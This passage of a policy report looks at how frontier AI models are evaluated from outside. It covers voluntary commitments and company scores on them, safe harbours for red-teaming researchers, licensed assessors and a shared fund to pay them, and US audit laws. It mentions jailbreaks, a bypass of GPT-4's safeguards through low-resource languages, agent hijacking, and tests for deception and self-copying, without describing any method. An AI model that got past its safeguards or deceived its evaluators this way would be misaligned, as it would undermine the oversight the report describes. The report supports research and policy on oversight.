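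The accord became more specific in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim for their board committees to meet by the January date to review compliance. These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because in January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. But a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. If the auditor helps to write those standards, it will soon be in the position Desai warns about.

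### Company money for outside evaluations

Some developers have also paid outsiders to build tests. In 2024 Anthropic called for such tests, giving the highest priority to those for its own AI Safety Levels, a scale its policy uses to require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The company sought tests of models' ability in cyberattacks, their help with biological and other weapons, and their ability to do AI research or copy themselves. It also wanted tests for deception and manipulation of public opinion.

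The economics of public goods would predict this order, since a developer is most willing to pay for the tests it needs for its own decisions. Others can still benefit, because a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons works on other companies' models too. Lower on its list, Anthropic also offered to pay for tests of bias, discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. The UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving's benchmark programme both left out tests of bias.

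Anthropic was also interested in methods too expensive for a small grant to cover. In an "uplift trial", researchers give the same task to two groups of people, only one of which can use the model, and compare how well they do. The difference between the groups directly measures how much the model helps people do the task, whereas a benchmark measures only how well the model answers questions. Anthropic hoped to run such trials regularly with thousands of participants, and offered to pay for the participant networks and software the trials would require.

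The value of this offer is hard to judge. Anthropic mentioned "a range of funding options" but gave no total budget or minimum number of grants, so nobody could later show that it had spent less than it promised.

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming methods. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Even with the philanthropists' share, the fund is about the size of one year of CAISI's budget. It can pay for a number of useful research projects, but it couldn't replace a public institute on the scale of Britain's.

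### How companies scored on the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether the sixteen companies had kept their promises to the White House. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company did external red-teaming. They used an AI search tool to help find evidence for each indicator in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met and zero for the rest.

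OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that had signed earlier generally did better, but they also had more time to act. The first seven had about seventeen months before the cut-off, while Apple had five.

A company could score zero without having broken its promise. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some may have had good security but preferred not to describe it. Others, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, largely didn't develop models and so had little to protect.

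The method can also score companies too highly, because it relies on what they say about themselves. A company that invited two outsiders for an afternoon could get the same point for external red-teaming as one that hired fifty for a month.

The totals barely measure outside testing, because only three of the 30 indicators directly concern it. One covers external red-teaming, and two cover rewards for people who report flaws. A company could do nothing on these three and still score 90%.

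Even a perfect score would not show that the promises had changed anything, since the leading developers might have hired red-teamers anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report, six months after making a commitment, on what it has done to meet it. This would take little effort and would at least distinguish companies that had done nothing from those that had acted without disclosing it.

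### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores look very poor, but the standard was demanding. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from, and they follow a proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the paper's co-authors. The scores are also based on documents, so a company may do more or less than it has written down.

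Comparing the companies with each other avoids some of these problems. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. A company could therefore score three times the median by copying what its competitors had already published. The gap was widest on governance, where the combined best was 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI's framework scored 25% on third-party replication of evaluations.

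For evaluators, the most important weakness is the lack of clear thresholds. A safety framework is supposed to be a set of if-then commitments, with evaluations showing whether the "if" condition has been met. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. An outside evaluator could therefore run a flawless test and still be unable to tell whether the result had crossed the company's threshold.

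The "then" part was often vague too. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and didn't make clear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues accept that some flexibility may be sensible while the science is uncertain. But with wording this vague, outsiders can't predict how a company will respond to a bad result, or show afterwards that it broke its commitment.

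### When a company withdraws a promise

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. Two months after the assessment, the highest-scoring company became a much more prominent example.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

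There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful company stops and its competitors don't, less careful companies will build the most advanced models, and the pause may make nobody safer. Anthropic also published the new policy, which is better than quietly ignoring the old one.

But if three developers are about level and each promises to pause only if it has a significant lead, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their models become. Stelling and colleagues had warned of a similar problem. They found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

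The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic made in Seoul, where signatories said they would not develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let each company set its own thresholds. No court or agency is responsible for deciding whether the policy violates them.

Funders such as Coefficient Giving paid for evaluations partly because a clear result would trigger a response the company had promised. A company can drop that promise in one revision of its policy. If it does, the result may still persuade a government or embarrass the company, but the funders can no longer count on it to stop anything.

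### Voluntary practice as a first draft of the law

Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that it is still early, and that good company practice often becomes law later. Their best example is the safety frameworks, which companies were publishing before any law required it. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one, and developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to the AI Office.

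This reply is partly right. When one company makes a specific commitment, its competitors find it harder to claim that the thing can't be done, and legislators have a working example to copy. Legislators writing a law in 2022 would have had to invent safety frameworks from nothing.

Turning a company's own promises into law, however, gives the company a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A promise to "consider" outside testing is much harder to break than a promise to have every major model tested, so it carries less legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

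The fine is also small for companies of this size. In the invented example of the cyberattack test, publishing would have cost the developer a net $1 million. If it had promised to publish, a single fine at the Californian maximum for breaking that promise would also be $1 million. With any chance of escaping the fine, the developer would lose less on average by breaking the promise.

Voluntary commitments can also take the place of a law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes the White House Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules at a time of growing public concern. If the Accord calms voters and members of Congress, it could delay the legislation that supporters expect to follow. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but they gave no date for legislation and no condition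 that would require it.

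## The case for protected access for independent researchers

Most voluntary promises about outside testing let the developer pick the testers, and that choice affects what they find. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) report that OpenAI admitted its outside testers for GPT-4 came disproportionately from English-speaking universities in the United States, Canada and Britain. After the release, other researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by using languages in which little text is available. A more varied group of testers might have caught this problem earlier, though that isn't certain.

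Supporters of protected access argue that developers shouldn't choose who tests their models. They want any qualified researcher acting in good faith to be able to test a model already on the market without risking a lawsuit or losing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets out how this could work. According to Klyman and colleagues, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

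### Why an ordinary account is not enough

Anyone with a paid account can send prompts to a released model, but developers' terms of service forbid users from seeking violent, hateful or otherwise harmful output. Testers often have to seek such output, for example by asking a chatbot how to build a weapon to find out whether it will explain. These prompts look the same to the developer whether a researcher or a criminal sends them.

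Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. One was the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their paper, who had studied whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

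Some research never happens because of these rules. Researchers described choosing milder subjects or sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, which the authors call an imperfect sample. The sample leaves out people whom the rules deterred completely, so it could understate the problem. The paper could also overstate the problem, because it argues for changing the rules.

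Much of the testing concentrated on Meta and OpenAI. Researchers could download Meta's Llama 2 and test it on their own computers, without an account that Meta could suspend, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

### The promise not to sue

In the United States, a developer might sue a tester under two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted work.

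Longpre and colleagues drafted a promise that AI developers could make to researchers. The developer would agree not to bring claims against researchers for bypassing technical locks and to treat their research as authorized under computer fraud law. It would also waive any terms of use that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

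The protection a safe harbour gives depends heavily on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for some security research, but both reserved the "sole discretion" to make that decision. A company with that power could withdraw protection after an embarrassing result. Under the proposal, researchers would have to follow published rules, and in a dispute they could justify their conduct to a court.

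The risk of a lawsuit may be smaller than researchers fear. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people with legitimate access to a database don't break the computer fraud law when they use the database for an improper purpose. By the same reasoning, someone who types a forbidden prompt into their own account has arguably broken a contract but hasn't hacked anything. But the law remains unclear. The closest AI example that Longpre and colleagues give is OpenAI's claim, in a copyright case, that the *New York Times* had hacked its model. That dispute was between two large companies, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a graduate student.

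A developer can waive its own legal claims against researchers, but it can't give them permission to break criminal law. In certain countries, for example, generating some images is illegal whatever the reason. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reports. Longpre and colleagues want governments to give similar guidance on AI testing.

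### Protection against suspension

Researchers protected from lawsuits can still lose their accounts, so Longpre and colleagues propose a "technical safe harbour". The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith, and would promise not to limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

Someone still has to distinguish researchers from criminals. Developers could give access keys to universities, public bodies and non-profit organisations, which would approve their own researchers. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The company would no longer choose the researchers, which would also save it some work. The University of Michigan was the intermediary in a similar arrangement for research on Meta's social media data.

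The other option is to review cases after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues sketch a version that also uses advance registration:

1. The researcher registers a name, institution, access key, research topic and timetable, including any forbidden subjects the work will involve.
2. If the company's monitoring flags the account, staff look for a registration. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account as usual.
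3. If there is one, they check that the institution is on an agreed list, that the prompts fit the research plan, and that the researcher hasn't broken the rules on reporting flaws.
4. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it must give its reasons to the institution or the project's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within a fixed period such as 30 days.

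Under this system, the company can still act quickly, but it has to justify its decision. The system would have done little for Southen unless a recognised institution had sponsored him. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the US National AI Research Resource could help choose the institutions. Any such list will probably favour universities over artists, journalists and campaigners.

Researchers would have duties too. They would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They couldn't disrupt systems, destroy data or violate users' privacy. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

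### What seven developers allowed

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024. In the table, "security research" means looking for ways to break into accounts or systems, not ways to get a model to produce harmful output.

| Developer | Safe harbour | Known suspensions of researchers | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some research on model safety | Yes | Yes |
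| Google | None | None reported | None found |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's discretion | Yes | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at the company's discretion | None reported | None found |
| Midjourney | None | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but it allowed stress tests if testers reported harmful output | None reported | None found |

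No developer offered full protection. Harrington and Vermeulen couldn't confirm that Midjourney had an appeals process. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to model safety only after reading a draft of the proposal, which suggests that public pressure can change these policies with little effort.

OpenAI has since gone further. By July 2024 it had promised safe harbour for research on problems with its models, under the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws. In March 2026 it launched a separate bounty for safety problems that aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* describes one problem it covers, in which an attacker's text hijacks an AI agent.

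OpenAI offers researchers less protection against suspension. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers who receive credits must still follow the company's usage policy. They can appeal through the help centre if they think they lost an account by mistake, but the FAQ does not commit OpenAI to a deadline or an independent reviewer.

Anthropic's rules are stricter, according to Claude Help Center's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Researchers in the programme get no exemption from its usage policy, and Anthropic acts when an organisation's rate of violations reaches its normal threshold. Anthropic suggests that researchers who need to break the policy apply to its safety bug bounty if they specialise in jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to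 seek an exemption.

The exemption for employees' collaborators is almost exactly what supporters of protected access object to. Anthropic has a sensible reason for it, since employees can vouch for their collaborators, but a critic whom nobody at Anthropic knows can't get it, however good their research is.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that any company can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as ordinary security. It could spare each developer from writing its own policy, but it protects researchers only if the company whose model they are testing has adopted it.

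### Free credits and their conditions

Running large numbers of prompts costs money, so some developers give researchers credits. OpenAI offers up to $1,000, valid for a year, to people at universities, research organisations and non-profits that do research. They can study subjects including fairness, misuse and effects on society. Anthropic usually gives $1,000 for work it considers high priority on AI safety and alignment (getting models to pursue the aims people intend). In 2024, Cohere also had a programme for researchers who planned to publish peer-reviewed work. Google had none, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, and Midjourney banned automated use of its service.

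A $1,000 grant can pay for a small study of bias or refusals, but not for a long test of an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute's network test of Claude Mythos Preview allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that used all of them would cost $500, so the grant would cover only two.

OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants usually receive credits four to six weeks after a review. Someone who just misses the March review could wait until July for credits. Anthropic reviews applications monthly, but sometimes receives thousands in a week. It doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants and reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason.

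These conditions make favouritism hard to detect, since a rejected critic can't tell whether the problem was the proposal, the number of applicants or the likely findings. They don't prove that either company favours friendly researchers. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI staff helped. This is weak evidence, but the company could address the concern by publishing its criteria and results.

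OpenAI has been much more generous to scientists who want to use its models in research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes a programme that offers free access to advanced features as part of a $250 million initiative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists biology, physics and computer science among the eligible subjects, but not law or the social sciences, so a sociologist studying the effects of chatbots would have to apply for the much smaller evaluation credits.

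### Whom to tell about a flaw

A safe harbour protects researchers who find a flaw but doesn't establish whom they should tell. Freedom to Tinker reports that Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this problem at a workshop in October 2024. He said professional software testers have rules about whom to tell and when, whereas he usually wrote a paper about an AI flaw and put it online.

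Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice when the user writes in a particular language. A hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy have built chatbots on that model. The researcher can tell the developer but may not know about the three chatbots. Models from other developers may have the same weakness, and those developers need to know too.

A standard report would help each developer check the flaw. AI models can give different answers to the same question, so one screenshot isn't enough to confirm a flaw. The report would need to include the model version, the exact prompts, the settings, and how many times the flaw appeared in how many attempts. Each developer would also need a disclosure programme, with somewhere to send the report and a deadline for replying.

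Someone would then have to pass the report on to everyone affected. Many software flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE, so that companies can tell when they are dealing with the same problem. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to security flaws in its products, but not to jailbreaks or false statements by models, which it asks people to report through other channels. A hospital that checks the catalogue therefore won't find the medical advice problem.

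At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a possible system called coordinated flaw disclosure. It would include fuller public descriptions of models, automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes. Disputes are likely because a developer and a researcher can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it was a flaw. The system's scope would also expand as people found new uses for AI.

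### The European right to platform data

Researchers already have a stronger legal right to data from very large online platforms, which they can request under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act to study risks to society. Harrington and Vermeulen describe this right as a possible model for access to AI.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a body that does research on a non-profit basis or for a recognised public interest. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this definition may exclude groups that also campaign. A regulator vets the applications and can get help from an independent advisory body. The platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information.

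Anthropic can refuse credits for any reason, whereas under Article 40 a platform can't reject a proposal because the topic is unimportant to it or the results might be embarrassing. A platform could still dispute a request under the exception for confidential information, since companies regard much of their data as confidential.

The right may already apply to some AI products. In early 2024 the campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft for data, including data on public use of its Copilot chatbot. Harrington and Vermeulen think the law could cover models that Microsoft, Google and Meta build into their large platforms. It would be harder to apply the law to a model that a company sells only to other businesses.

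Unlike a safe harbour, Article 40 lets researchers request existing data, such as records of how people use a chatbot, but it doesn't guarantee them an account or protect them when they try to break a model's safeguards. Usage data can show things a benchmark can't, such as how often people ask a chatbot about suicide. But people expect these conversations to be private, so researchers would need strict controls or volunteers who donate their records.

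### Misuse, vetting and leaks

The most serious objection to a safe harbour is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who used a model to commit a crime would lose it. This is a good answer for the promise not to sue, because a real attacker is unlikely to rely on a developer's legal policy.

Investigating misuse afterwards is a weaker safeguard when researchers are protected against account suspension. A developer that bans an account after twenty jailbreak attempts may prevent the twenty-first from succeeding, but a later investigation can't undo a successful attack. The risk has grown since 2024 because models have become much better at cyberattacks. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that more evidence is needed on this trade-off.

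Developers could limit the risk by giving broad protection to tests for bias, false information or harmful advice, and requiring closer checks for work on weapons and cyberattacks. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere let the public attack their models without the usual bans for forbidden prompts. More than 2,200 people took part, using secure laptops and a process for reporting flaws. This showed that developers can suspend their usual rules for a short, supervised event, but not that doing so would be safe for months on researchers' own computers.

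Vetting would also cost money. Anthropic probably couldn't interview thousands of applicants a week, and a university held responsible for its researchers' misuse will want to check them carefully. Reviewing only the accounts that developers suspend would be much cheaper. Harrington and Vermeulen found that suspension rates seemed quite low, so a small team might be able to handle the appeals.

NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) warns that outside access can expose trade secrets and private data, and calls for vetting before researchers see certain parts of a system. These risks are smaller under a safe harbour that covers only released models, because researchers would see only what any customer can see. They could still publish a dangerous jailbreak. Researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a software bug so that the company can fix it, but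 an AI developer may not be able to remove a weakness from a model completely. For the worst flaws, researchers may need to publish the finding without the method.

A developer can also withdraw a safe harbour, because it is a voluntary promise. Congress could make the protection more durable. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress already encourages companies to protect security research but hasn't done the same for AI safety research.

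Longpre and colleagues see a safe harbour as a minimum condition for other kinds of access, though it provides neither money nor deep access itself. It also protects public investment in research. Without one, a university with a £200,000 grant for a year-long study of jailbreaks could lose its account halfway through. Funders could reduce that risk by asking the developer for written protection before the project starts.

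## The case for licensed assessors paid from a common fund

A developer can withdraw a safe harbour or an access agreement, and a government or foundation can stop giving grants. Supporters of licensed assessment therefore argue that outside evaluation needs a basis in law. They want laws that require large developers to undergo assessment and assessors to hold a licence. Many also want to stop developers from choosing and paying their assessors.

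A legal duty would give assessors steady work. An organisation funded by one-year grants can't easily hire specialists away from AI companies or spend three years building a test. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe philanthropic money as unpredictable and too scarce to pay for as many assessments as governments and the public are calling for.

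The proposal follows the example of TÜV, the German inspection system. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into a system that now covers cars and medical devices. But brewery owners had a good reason to pay for inspections, because an exploding boiler would damage their own property. If an AI model helps somebody carry out a cyberattack, most of the damage falls on people other than the developer. Developers therefore have less reason to set up inspections themselves, which makes the case for a legal duty stronger than the TÜV story suggests.

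A buyer who can't judge an AI model usually can't judge an evaluation of it either, and a licence shows that someone has checked the assessor's skills and independence. Proposals to pay assessors from a common fund come from a different concern, the suspicion that assessors go easy on clients who could replace them, as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron.

### Frontier AI auditing and its levels of assurance

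*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, proposes a profession of private auditors, some of them non-profit. They would use deep access to a company's confidential information to check its claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with accepted standards. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

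Licensed assessors would examine the whole company as well as its models. Tests of the model alone would not show whether the company stores its weights on a badly protected server, or whether managers ignore warnings from their own safety staff.

Auditors would use four AI Assurance Levels to report how much confidence a reader can have in their findings. At level 1, they rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly report on one system. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

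These levels would help readers of a report like METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR explained this limit in prose, but a stated level would let a hospital or insurer see it immediately and compare the report with other audits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards for the profession and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be a non-profit similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The paper is less definite about payment, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

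### Independent verification organisations

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the need for an independent verification organisation (IVO) would depend on how people use an AI system. An employer might use one model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the screening would need an IVO. Lawmakers would decide which uses are risky enough. A designation body, inside or outside government, would license IVOs for particular kinds of work, so one licensed to evaluate AI tutors in schools couldn't automatically evaluate a model's skill at cyberattack.

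Before testing, the IVO would record a plan that sets out the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. The designation body would check that the IVO's requests for information were proportionate. The IVO would then report its findings. The company could dispute them, or fix the problems and have the IVO test again.

If a company withheld important information, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would prevent the company from getting a clean result by hiding its records. An IVO would also have to refuse consulting work from the companies it evaluates, so that it couldn't sell them fixes for the faults it found.

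IVOs would supply evidence, and others would decide how to act on it. A regulator might order a correction, and an insurer might raise its premiums.

### Whom the fund would charge, and how much

Koivula and Tlaie would charge the leading AI companies 0.05% of their capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to the average fee that an S&P 500 company pays its financial auditors. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the first members and provide the initial funding, so companies would join voluntarily, at least at the start.

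Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay in advance and lets the fund enforce payment of unpaid bills. The law would first cover frontier developers and later businesses that use AI built by others. Each company's fee would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as how many model families it has, how often it changes them and how complex the assessment is. Smaller companies would pay less under a sliding scale. Kalkar and colleagues don't propose a percentage.

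If three developers had annual revenues of $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion, a 0.1% charge on revenue would raise $50 million a year, five times CAISI's budget. The developers would pay $30 million, $15 million and $5 million. If they passed on the whole cost, a customer with a $20 monthly subscription would pay two cents more a month.

A compulsory charge also solves the free-rider problem, because a developer that owes it by law can't drop out and let the others pay.

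How much each developer pays depends heavily on what the charge is based on. If all three developers need the same amount of assessment and pay by workload, each owes about $16.7 million, or roughly 0.06% of the largest company's revenue and 0.33% of the smallest's. A charge on revenue is easier on small companies, but it raises almost nothing from a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers. A charge on capital expenditure may raise much less from a developer that rents its computers than from one that builds data centres, even if their models are equally powerful.

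### Who would choose the assessor

In both designs the fund chooses and pays the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to switch to assessing other companies after a set period, so that they didn't become too close to one developer.

Under the process Kalkar and colleagues describe, a fund administrator would work under the designation body but be governed separately, and neither developers nor IVOs could help govern it. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting their plans. A committee with fixed terms would first reject any bid that was technically inadequate or insecure, then compare prices only among the rest. If several IVOs qualified, they could take turns or compete. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification,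 but couldn't pick a replacement.

The administrator would pay the IVO at agreed stages, such as when it delivered its evidence. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result. It would also get no bonus for finding more faults, because that would give it a reason to report trivial ones.

Pooling the money doesn't eliminate the largest payer's influence. In the example, one developer supplies 60% of the fund, and it can threaten to leave if membership is voluntary. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. If the charge were compulsory, a developer that wanted to pay less would have to persuade legislators to lower the rate, which is harder and more public than threatening to leave.

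### What the fund would hold back, and how it would settle disputes

Suppose the administrator in the example spends $30 million of its $50 million on evaluations, enough for fifteen tests at $2 million each. Kalkar and colleagues would divide the rest among four other accounts, although they don't suggest amounts. The administrator might put $8 million in a protected reserve, $6 million into shared methods and training, $2 million into public reporting, and $4 million into running the fund.

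The fund would keep a reserve to pay for repeating an evaluation, retesting a system after a repair, or responding to an incident. Neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto this spending. Without a reserve, the fund might commit its whole budget in January and have nothing left to investigate a serious incident in June.

If a developer refused to hand over its training records, for example, it would have to suggest an alternative, such as letting the IVO read them at its offices. An arbitration authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough, and its decision would be final and legally binding. A fund can't make a reluctant developer grant access, so the authority's power to compel access is as important as the money.

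Disputes over the findings would go to a panel from one or more other IVOs. The administrator would select the panel and pay it from the reserve. If the parties still disagreed, the record would still list the issue as unresolved.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing institutions, but none is a complete precedent. Drug companies pay fees that support the US drug regulator's reviews, but a government agency does the reviewing. Companies also pay for the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US government and the car industry. It keeps its sponsors out of project reviews, but it does research and doesn't assess individual companies.

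### What the laws require

By autumn 2026, several American states had passed laws on AI assessors, but most of these laws don't require developers to use one.

| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo assessment? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes, large developers every year | Independent audit of compliance with the law |
| California SB 813 | Law; state must set criteria by 2028 | No | State designates IVOs |
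| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by 2029 | No | AI auditors must register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot programme | No | State can approve up to five IVOs |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, if it passes, for large and very large developers | Annual audits, plus licensed IVOs for the largest companies |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under the AI Act | Signatories only, in specified circumstances | Independent assessment in those circumstances |

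Illinois has the strongest of the state laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), California's and New York's laws on frontier developers do not require such audits.

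The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's main section, which requires, among other things, that the developer publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can forbid copying or note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy to protect trade secrets or security.

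Developers in Illinois still hire and pay their own auditors. The law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

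California regulates assessors, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out any duty on developers to use an IVO. It also lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. A developer might still want an audit because one that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from its model, although it doesn't decide the case. Connecticut offers a similar incentive. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies that pass verification there can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

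From 2029, the other Californian law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from selling or conducting the AI audits it covers. Legislators weakened one of its safeguards, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Unless another conflict-of-interest rule prevents it, an auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

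Koivula and Tlaie note that Europe's Code of Practice requires independent assessments only in specified situations. The duty is therefore narrower than the one in Illinois, which applies to every large developer every year.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act, goes further than any of the state laws. It would require an annual audit of whether a large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, had followed its own safety framework. It defines a very large developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Roughly five developers qualify, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

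Each very large developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Kalkar and colleagues describe this as an assessment every six months. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other controls were good enough. An Illinois auditor doesn't have to make this judgment, which is harder than checking whether the company had followed them. Under the bill, controls are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No evaluator can reliably measure either the benefits or the risk.

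Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that was 30 days late with its annual audit might owe $30 million. The largest fine in Illinois is a tenth of that. The developer would still hire the IVO, so the bill would license assessors and create demand for them, but it would not set up a common fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues want.

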